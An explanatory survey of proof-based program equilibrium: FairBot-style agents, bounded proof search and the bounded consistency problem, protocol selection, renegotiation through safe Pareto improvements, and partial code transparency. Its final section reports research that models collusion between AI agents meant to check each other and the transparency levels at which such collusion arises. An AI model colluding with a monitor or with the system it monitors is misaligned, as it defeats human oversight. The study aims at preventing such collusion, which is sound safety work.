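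When a program's search for proofs of up to k symbols fails, a proof of at most k symbols cannot always show what the program does next. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program that does the opposite of what it proves about itself. In the game with protocols, the program would look for a proof of at most k symbols that it falls back against its own copy. It would adopt P if it found one and fall back otherwise.

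1. Suppose the program finds such a proof. Then it adopts P, so the proof has a false conclusion, which is impossible in a sound system.
2. The search therefore fails, and the program falls back.
3. So "the program falls back" is true, but has no proof of at most k symbols. If it had one, the search would have found it.

A certificate can thus require more resources than the search it is about. This program is contrived, but the same difficulty arises with a much simpler one, which Duclaux and colleagues call CupodTrollBot. With bound k, CupodTrollBot looks for a proof that the opponent's text is identical to the stored text of one particular program. It defects if it finds a proof and otherwise cooperates.

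CupodTrollBot's text differs from a FairBot's, so its search fails and it cooperates. If the FairBot also has bound k, it needs a proof of at most k symbols that this search fails. A short PA proof shows that the texts differ by identifying a place where they do. A PA proof that they are identical would therefore lead, in a few more lines, to a contradiction. So the FairBot would have the proof it needs if it could prove that no PA proof of up to slightly more than k symbols reaches a contradiction.

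The converse also holds. If PA proves a contradiction, it can prove any sentence in a few more lines, including the false sentence that the texts are identical. A proof that the search fails therefore yields a proof that PA has no proof of a contradiction within a limit slightly below k symbols.

### The bounded consistency problem

Con(n) is the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. PA proves Con(n) for each particular n. The bounded consistency problem is whether PA can do so with a proof of about n symbols, and Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer.

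*Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys what logicians do know. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that any proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0, and asked whether a polynomial number of symbols is enough. Pudlák later proved that it is. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), an essay on whether we can know that PA is consistent, states both results for PA.

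Friedman's limit comes from a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most n symbols". The sentence is true, and any proof of it needs more than n symbols, as with the program that does the opposite of what it proves. A short argument derives the sentence from a statement of limited consistency, so that statement can't have a very short proof either.

For the upper limit, Pudlák uses the fact that a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. PA can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all its sentences. It can then show that every line of such a proof is true, so the last line isn't a contradiction. This argument takes far fewer symbols than checking every text.

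The two limits leave a wide gap. Suppose ε were 1/2 and the polynomial were n². For n = 10¹², Friedman's result would rule out proofs of under a million symbols, and Pudlák's would guarantee one of at most 10²⁴, so a bound of 10¹² lies between them. For some other proof systems, Pudlák gives much closer limits, with a lower limit proportional to n/(log n)² and an upper limit proportional to n. Even these don't settle whether n symbols are enough, because that depends on the constant factors.

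*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) notes that the sentence Con(n) has only about log n symbols. If PA could prove Con(n) for all n at once, specialising that one proof would give a proof of each Con(n) in about log n symbols. Friedman's limit rules out proofs that short, which gives another way to derive Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The limit also explains why the bounded form of Löb's theorem doesn't help here, since it needs one proof that covers every k.

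According to the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Pudlák's earlier work wasn't quite enough to prove that bounded programs cooperate. The programs often referred to the lengths of proofs about them, and most of the new work dealt with those references.

### Nine undecided pairs

Duclaux and colleagues left nine of the 78 pairings undecided, and all nine depend on the bounded consistency problem. In each, one side is either a FairBot or the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other cooperates". If no certificate fits within the bound, that side defects and the other cooperates. CupodTrollBot would then get 0 against a FairBot, and the FairBot 3.

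In another of the nine, a FairBot plays a program that runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so this program cooperates. To prove that, the FairBot would need a certificate that its own search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that runs both of PrudentBot's tests in the same system with the bound k. For large k it defects against a program that always cooperates, as it should. But two copies cooperate only if a certificate fits, and otherwise both defect. This is because each has to prove that the other defects against DefectBot, and that defection results from a failed search. The same goes for PrudentBot against FairBot.

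Certificates wouldn't always help PrudentBot. Whether or not a certificate fits, PrudentBot defects against the program that cooperates unless it proves that the other will defect. That program cooperates if no certificate fits, which gives PrudentBot 3, but defects if one does, which gives PrudentBot 1.

They also would not necessarily make cooperation more common. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, starting from 1,000 random mixtures of eight programs. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation under the assumption that no certificate fits. Under the opposite assumption, 959 did, and in the other 41 every program was still defecting when the simulation stopped. One likely reason is that FairBot earns less when certificates fit, because it then cooperates with two programs that it would otherwise exploit.

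All the proof-based programs in these matches have the same bound, and the known limits give no answer in that case. Different bounds should settle some of the cases. If CupodTrollBot has bound k and the FairBot's bound is well above Pudlák's upper limit for Con(k), the certificate fits and both cooperate. If the FairBot's bound is instead well below k^ε, Friedman's limit rules out the certificate and the FairBot defects. A difference in bounds that wouldn't affect the outcome between two FairBots may therefore decide it when one program has to prove that the other's search fails.

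### Trying proposals in order under a limit

Critch and colleagues pose the problem of limited search with several proposals as a game with a third action, encroachment, which is even more tempting and harmful than defection. Mutual cooperation gives (2,2), mutual defection (1,1) and mutual encroachment (0,0). They ask for a program that tries first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches if both attempts fail. It should reach (2,2) with a FairBot and (1,1) with a program that encroaches unless it proves that the other will defect. They expect the second search to be difficult because it depends on the first one failing.

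The same difficulty arises when X looks for agreement on P and then on Q, while Y accepts only Q. Y has to prove that X's search for P fails. Y's code shows that Y never adopts P, so the search must fail if PA has no contradiction of about the length of X's search bound. If every search has the same bound, whether Y can prove this failure within its bound depends on the bounded consistency problem.

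With unlimited searches, the remedy was to search for Q in a stronger system. Duclaux and colleagues remark that when searches are limited, there is no stronger system to move to, so the programs can only raise the bound. For lists of proposals, this suggests that both programs should increase the bound with each proposal, so that the search for Q has room for a certificate that the search for P failed.

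The proof of the bounded theorem suggests how much larger the bounds must be. It should still work for one particular k if the assumption □P → P has a long proof, provided that the later bound exceeds the number of symbols needed to check a proof that long. Suppose a certificate for a search of k symbols takes k² symbols, and checking takes 100 symbols for each symbol checked. If the first bound is 10⁶, the next three must be about 10¹⁴, 10³⁰ and 10⁶². In the earlier coin example, two programs with different definitions of fairness needed at least 25 proof levels to agree. At this growth rate, the 25th bound would have about 134 million decimal digits. If certificates were only ten times as long as the searches, each bound would only need to be about 1,000 times the previous one.

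X's author could also keep the later bound and shorten the earlier search. The earlier search must still be long enough to find agreement on P when the other program accepts P, but the length of the required proof grows only with log k. This looks like a promising approach to the problem that Critch and colleagues pose.

If all the programs share one proof system, as they do in the work of Duclaux and colleagues, the only remedy is a larger budget. Otherwise, a bounded search can run in a stronger system. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves Con(n) for PA by substituting n. As Pudlák points out, such a proof takes only about log n symbols. If X and Y look for P in PA+1 and for Q in PA+2, a single proof in PA+2 shows that the search for P fails at every k. The bounded theorem should then apply to Q, with the same bound for both searches. Running PrudentBot's second test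 in PA+1 should likewise let two bounded copies cooperate for large k.

Programs with limited searches may also be able to agree when their levels differ. With unlimited searches, Y could not look for Q in PA+1 if X first had to fail to find P in PA+1. With limited searches, PA+1 can prove that X fails to find P, so a large enough bound for Q should work.

The bound might have to be enormous if X's failed search ran in a stronger system than Y's. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for the system one level up. If the conjecture is true, Y's bound would have to grow faster than any power of X's. The paper proves that PA does have polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) when the stronger system is PA plus slow consistency, a weaker relative of the usual consistency axiom. A weaker claim than the conjecture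 is that for every system there is some other system whose Con(n) it can't prove in polynomial length. According to Pudlák, even this would imply that P ≠ NP, so the general conjecture will be hard to settle.

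## What the programs must share before the search begins

Two programs can face two separate problems when coordinating. In the assurance problem, program X would adopt protocol P if it had a guarantee that program Y would too. In the selection problem, either protocol P or protocol Q would work, but X and Y have to arrive at the same one.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a problem of assurance. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each has reason to fear that the other will defect. In the game with P and Q, a program that breaks an agreement gets 0, so neither has a reason to break one, and the only difficulty is selecting a protocol. A court that enforced every contract would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but X and Y would still have to decide which protocol to write into their contract.

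A Löbian circle can take the place of the court, and it needs little preparation. Two FairBots that both propose P can be written in different programming languages and use different proof systems, as long as the proof systems have a common core. Slepnev later complained that people expected a theory of fairness to follow from this result, because he regarded fairness and enforcement as independent issues.

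### What each construction takes as given

Constructions that handle more of the selection problem require their authors to have more in common. All of them require readable code, and those with limited search also require large enough bounds.

| Construction | What the authors must also have in common |
|---|---|
| Programs that compare texts | The whole text |
| FairBots with one proposal | The proposal and a core proof system |
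| Lists with rising proof levels | An acceptable proposal that both programs reach together, and compatible levels |
| Fairness points on a grid | The fallback, the grid, a similar order, compatible levels and a way of reading shared dice |
| Fairness curves with a list of products | The fallback, the list of products, matching levels and a way of reading shared dice |
| Proposals drawn at random | Some of the same candidate splits, one draw per proof level, and actions that identify the split |

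The need for a shared fallback is easy to overlook. The grid scheme assumes that the base game has a single equilibrium and measures all gains from that equilibrium. But in the game with P and Q, both programs adopting P is an equilibrium, and so is both adopting Q. If X's author treats P as the fallback and Y's author treats Q as the fallback, X adopts P and Y adopts Q whenever their searches fail.

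Authors who use the same definition of fairness can still disagree about which deal is fair if they disagree about the fallback. Suppose two programs divide 10 coins and both authors favour the Nash bargaining solution. If Y's author believes that neither program would get anything without a deal, the solution gives each program 5 coins. If X's author believes that X would get 2 coins without a deal and Y none, it gives X 6 and Y 4. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the programs then settle on 5 coins for X and 4 for Y and throw one away.

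The programs also need names for the protocols that both read the same way, such as the letters P and Q. Suppose X prefers P, Y prefers Q, and both run identical code that refers to the protocols only as "my favourite" and "the other program's favourite". If the code picks "my favourite", X adopts P and Y adopts Q, and if it picks the other's, they swap and still don't match. A shared coin doesn't help if heads means "my favourite" to both. Without shared names, some difference between the programs would have to break the tie.

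In the scheme with random draws, the authors' different draws can break the tie. *A closer look at modal bargaining agents* describes a variant in which each program tries to prove only that it will get a certain payoff, so the statement it has to prove doesn't name an action. This might reduce the need for shared names, but the variant is untested.

### What the environment can supply

In a forum discussion of schemes for splitting a gain, one participant asked why the programs shouldn't also tell each other beforehand which splits they considered fair, since they already followed a common protocol and shared a source of random numbers.

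This would make the programs much simpler. Each would find the split with the largest product of payoffs among those that are fair by every program's standard. It would then carry out its part of that split if PA proved that the result would be fair by its own standard. In the game with P and Q, if each program's favourite is fair by its own standard, that split is (2,2). The two searches form a Löbian circle, and the programs don't need a grid or rising proof levels.

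Another participant wanted as little prior coordination as possible. Ideally, the programs would find what they need in an environment that doesn't depend on who they are, and deduce the rest about each other. Such an environment can contain Schelling points, which are options that people choose without communicating because they stand out, such as the main station as a place to meet. The participant would count a natural order of the payoffs as a Schelling point, and perhaps a natural list of products. But the shape of another program's fairness set seemed to require an infinite exchange of information that no program could get from the environment.

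The programs read each other's code, and Y's code has to determine which splits Y accepts, so X could work out Y's fairness set if Y's author wrote it in a form that X recognised. The authors would then need a common format, but they wouldn't have to exchange the sets beforehand.

The two programs' lists don't always have to be in exactly the same order. Suppose each program accepts its own favourite and (2,2), X's list starts with (3,2), and Y's starts with (2,3). If both look for (2,2) in PA+3, they still find it. But if Y's list starts with the most modest split, Y looks for (2,2) in PA+1 while X is looking for (3,2), and both end up with the fallback.

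The larger difficulty is that several orders can look natural. In the earlier example, with agreements worth (4,1) and (2,2), ranking by total payoff favors (4,1), ranking by the worse-off player's payoff favors (2,2), and ranking by the product of the payoffs gives a tie. An author who looks to the environment for an order still has to choose one of these measures.

### Settling the order first

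A third participant suggested letting the programs find an order by proof search before they look for a split. Each author prepares a bag of orders that the other author might also find natural. X draws an order from its bag and tries to prove in PA+1 that both programs will use it. If this fails, X puts the order back, draws again and searches in PA+2, and so on. Y does the same with its own bag. If they agree on an order in PA+n, they go through the splits in that order, starting in PA+(n+1), and skip any they find unacceptable.

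As long as the bags overlap, the chance of having found no match shrinks with every pair of draws, one from each bag. Suppose each bag holds 100 orders, ten of which are in both. Each pair then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching. The chance of no match is about 37% after 1,000 pairs and less than 1% after 5,000.

One objection was that the programs could use their shared randomness to pick an order in a single step. The reply was that they would also have to agree on how to interpret the randomness, which is much like agreeing on an order.

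Whether the two-stage search ends the regress depends on whether the authors care which order they get. If X thinks P is fair and Y thinks Q is fair, they get (2,2) whether P or Q comes first. Choosing the order is then like choosing which side of the road to drive on, and random draws are a good way to do it. The participant who made the suggestion assumed the authors would be indifferent to the order.

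If both programs accept both protocols, however, the protocol that comes first determines who gets 3. X's author then has a reason to keep only orders that start with P, and Y's author to keep only orders that start with Q. The average payoffs are as follows, if a bag with both kinds of order holds them in equal numbers:

| | Y's bag has both kinds | Y's bag has only Q first |
|---|---|---|
| **X's bag has both kinds** | (2.5,2.5) | (2,3) |
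| **X's bag has only P first** | (3,2) | (0,0) |

The authors are now bargaining over orders instead of protocols. An author who insists on one kind of order gains 0.5 if the other is flexible and loses 2 if the other insists too. Insisting is therefore worthwhile whenever the author puts the chance that the other will insist below 20%. If both authors think so, both insist and get 0, and the proposal has moved the regress up one step, from protocols to orders.

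Both programmers have to know that there are two stages, even when nobody cares about the order. Otherwise, one program could start with the splits and look for (3,2) in PA+1 while the other was still looking for an order. Each program also has to recognise the step in the other's code that settles on an order, because that step isn't an action in the game.

### Why a cleverer program is unlikely to help

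Barasz and colleagues left selection as an open problem. They expected reasoning with probabilities to make it harder, since programs that can randomise face all the usual complexities of bargaining and some new ones.

Slepnev had argued earlier that no program would solve the problem simply by pursuing its own payoff. Other forum members hoped to write a program that looks for proofs of statements such as "if I cooperate, I get 2" and takes the action with the best proven result. Slepnev replied that if one such program played every game well, running it against itself in each game would give a canonical solution to all bargaining problems. Based on the literature, he thought it extremely unlikely that such a solution exists. He expected the problem to return if the payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were even slightly unequal. He considered it easy, however, in games where the players can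 transfer payoffs to each other.

One participant proposed a program that takes its safe action unless it can prove that its other action has a higher payoff. This seemed to work in several games with two actions per player, and it did not build in a notion of fairness. Slepnev answered that with more actions, somebody would have to choose in advance which combination the program tries to prove. The participant later dropped the idea for another reason. Two such programs might both keep their safe actions or both switch, but there was no proof that they could reach an outcome in which only one of them switches, even if both preferred it.

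Slepnev's argument rests on a judgement about the literature and isn't a proof. Another participant pointed to a 1953 paper by John Nash that seems to give a unique fair solution for two players in this setting. Slepnev tried to turn that solution into a program that maximises its own payoff and failed. Even if he had succeeded, X and Y would agree only if their authors had both chosen Nash's solution over the alternatives.

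He also suspected that some games have no definite solution because their descriptions leave out facts that would settle them in practice. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of bargaining, for example, the result depends on how impatient each player is, which a table of payoffs doesn't show. X and Y might be able to observe such facts in their environment, but their authors would still have to agree that patience should affect the result.

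### Renegotiating a failed agreement

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the choice between P and Q to the players and try to limit the loss when the players' choices differ. Their programs build on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave every player at least as well off, no matter how the players would have played without the change. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term.

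*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea to the choice between games. Suppose someone could add 1 to every payoff in the game with P and Q, so that the payoffs become (4,3) and (3,4) for the protocols and (1,1) for the fallback. This doesn't change the game's structure, so it is reasonable to assume that X and Y would play it as they would have played the original. Both then get 1 more, so we can recommend the new game without predicting which equilibrium they will reach.

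In the earlier example with two AI assistants, the renegotiation programs replace a bad default outcome only if both specify the same improvement. Against any other kind of program, a renegotiation program runs its default. An author may choose a default as inflexible as "always my slot" because the other side seems likely to submit a program that chooses its own slot unless it faces a program that never yields.

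If both programs must name the same improvement, the selection problem returns. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program accept a set of improvements, and the set can depend on the other program. A shared rule, the selection function, picks an efficient outcome from those that both programs accept.

Suppose X insists on P and Y insists on Q, so that the default outcome is (0,0). X's author adds every outcome that gives Y exactly 2 and X at least 2, from (2,2) to (3,2). Y's author adds every outcome that gives X exactly 2 and Y at least 2, from (2,2) to (2,3). Only (2,2) is in both sets, so the programs settle on it without either author having to know which improvement the other wanted.

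The programs do need the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing one is a pure coordination problem, with nothing to bargain over. If a new function would pick a different outcome, the programs can shrink their sets until only the outcome that the old function would have picked is left. The people who write the programs can therefore reach the same outcomes under any function and have no reason to prefer one. The paper likens this choice to agreeing on a programming language for programs that compare texts.

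A similar argument applies to lists of protocols, where a program can refuse the first protocol to get the second. But authors will be indifferent to the order only if they expect each other to adjust their programs in this way. An author who expects the other program to accept everything on the list will still want their own favourite at the top.

### The assumptions behind the floor

The guarantee that each player gets at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes depends on several further assumptions. The players choose their programs independently and know all the payoffs. Each program can tell from the other's code whether the other is also a renegotiation program. The possible outcomes form a continuous range, which shared random draws can provide, and a player who is indifferent about accepting more outcomes accepts them. The selection function must also be transitive, meaning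 that if we add options that are at least as good for everyone as the current choice, the new choice must not leave anyone worse off.

The most doubtful assumption, as discussed earlier, is that the other program won't respond to the added outcomes by accepting less. All three authors worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, when they wrote the paper. In its research agenda, the group now calls for revising the algorithm, because the algorithm offers the floor unconditionally and so leaves a counterpart little to lose by bargaining harder. The group also questions the requirement that programs verify how their counterparts would have responded to different programs. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need both sides to commit at the same time, but the group hasn't fully checked this.

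A softer fallback may also encourage people to demand more. For the authors who filled bags with orders, a fallback of 0 allows an equilibrium in which each insists 20% of the time and gets 2.4 on average. If renegotiation instead gives two insistent programs (2,2), insisting never does worse than being flexible and sometimes does better. Both authors may then insist all the time and get only 2. Renegotiation makes no fixed pair of programs worse off, but here it changes which programs the authors choose.

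The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, a player makes the same demands as if the other player had not taken part in the improvement. The authors in the example meet this condition because they choose their demands without seeing each other's programs. Under foreknowledge independence, a player makes the same demands as if they had known in advance that the other would not take part. An author who insists only because of the softer fallback violates this second condition. It is an open question whether counterparts need to require foreknowledge independence.

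Further rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guaranteed floor. Suppose X and Y must improve on the previous outcome in every round. X expects Y to eventually offer it almost 3 in return for tiny concessions, so X keeps Y's payoff just above 2. If Y expects the same of X, both payoffs rise in every round, but the programs might finish at (2.01,2.01). DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in such bargaining games, for any number of rounds and however small the margin, some beliefs that fit their assumptions leave the players within that margin of the floor.

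### How much of the code the programs must see

Barasz and colleagues think the most artificial part of their model is the perfectly reliable exchange of source code. In practice, a program might be able to test another program without seeing its code, or might know only which company made it.

Duclaux and colleagues model degrees of transparency by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program in a fixed library, and the opponent's actual program determines the belief. Under full transparency, the belief assigns probability 1 to the opponent's actual program, while under zero transparency it is the same for every opponent.

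Partial information about the other program isn't enough if players can still deviate undetected. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action the player wants. Then the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly the equilibria of the base game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if program X can observe program Y only on a set of test inputs, Y's author can write a program that passes every test and defects in the real game. X's observations deter defection only if Y can't distinguish the real game from a test.

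The paper's experiments use eight programs, including FairBot, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets −1. Each program has a caution level between 0 and 1. It cooperates if the probability it assigns to facing an opponent it would cooperate with, were that opponent's identity known, is at least its caution level.

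FairBot loses its guarantee under this rule. If a FairBot with a caution level of 0.8 faces DefectBot but assigns 80% probability to facing another FairBot, it cooperates and gets −1.

Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. Duclaux and colleagues used two kinds of signal, one based on how similarly programs behave and one based on how similar their code is. At each transparency level from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they calculated the equilibria and ran population simulations like the ones described earlier.

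With signals about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 leads to mutual defection. At transparency 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appears, and every simulated population reaches it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold is 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. At a caution level of 1, cooperation requires full transparency with either kind of signal, because even a small probability of facing the wrong opponent makes a program defect.

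Below the threshold, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they keep cycling. These results assume that no failure certificate fits within the search bound. If certificates do fit, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold.

The figure of 0.48 depends on the payoffs and on a library of only eight programs, so it is weak evidence of how much of a real system's code others would need to see. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether more transparency can ever support less cooperation. They use cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. To prevent such collusion, a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

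The experiments concern assurance problems, in which both players prefer cooperation to mutual defection. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium even with full transparency, but the simulated populations select cooperation. None of them had to choose between two outcomes like P and Q, where one player's gain is the other's loss.
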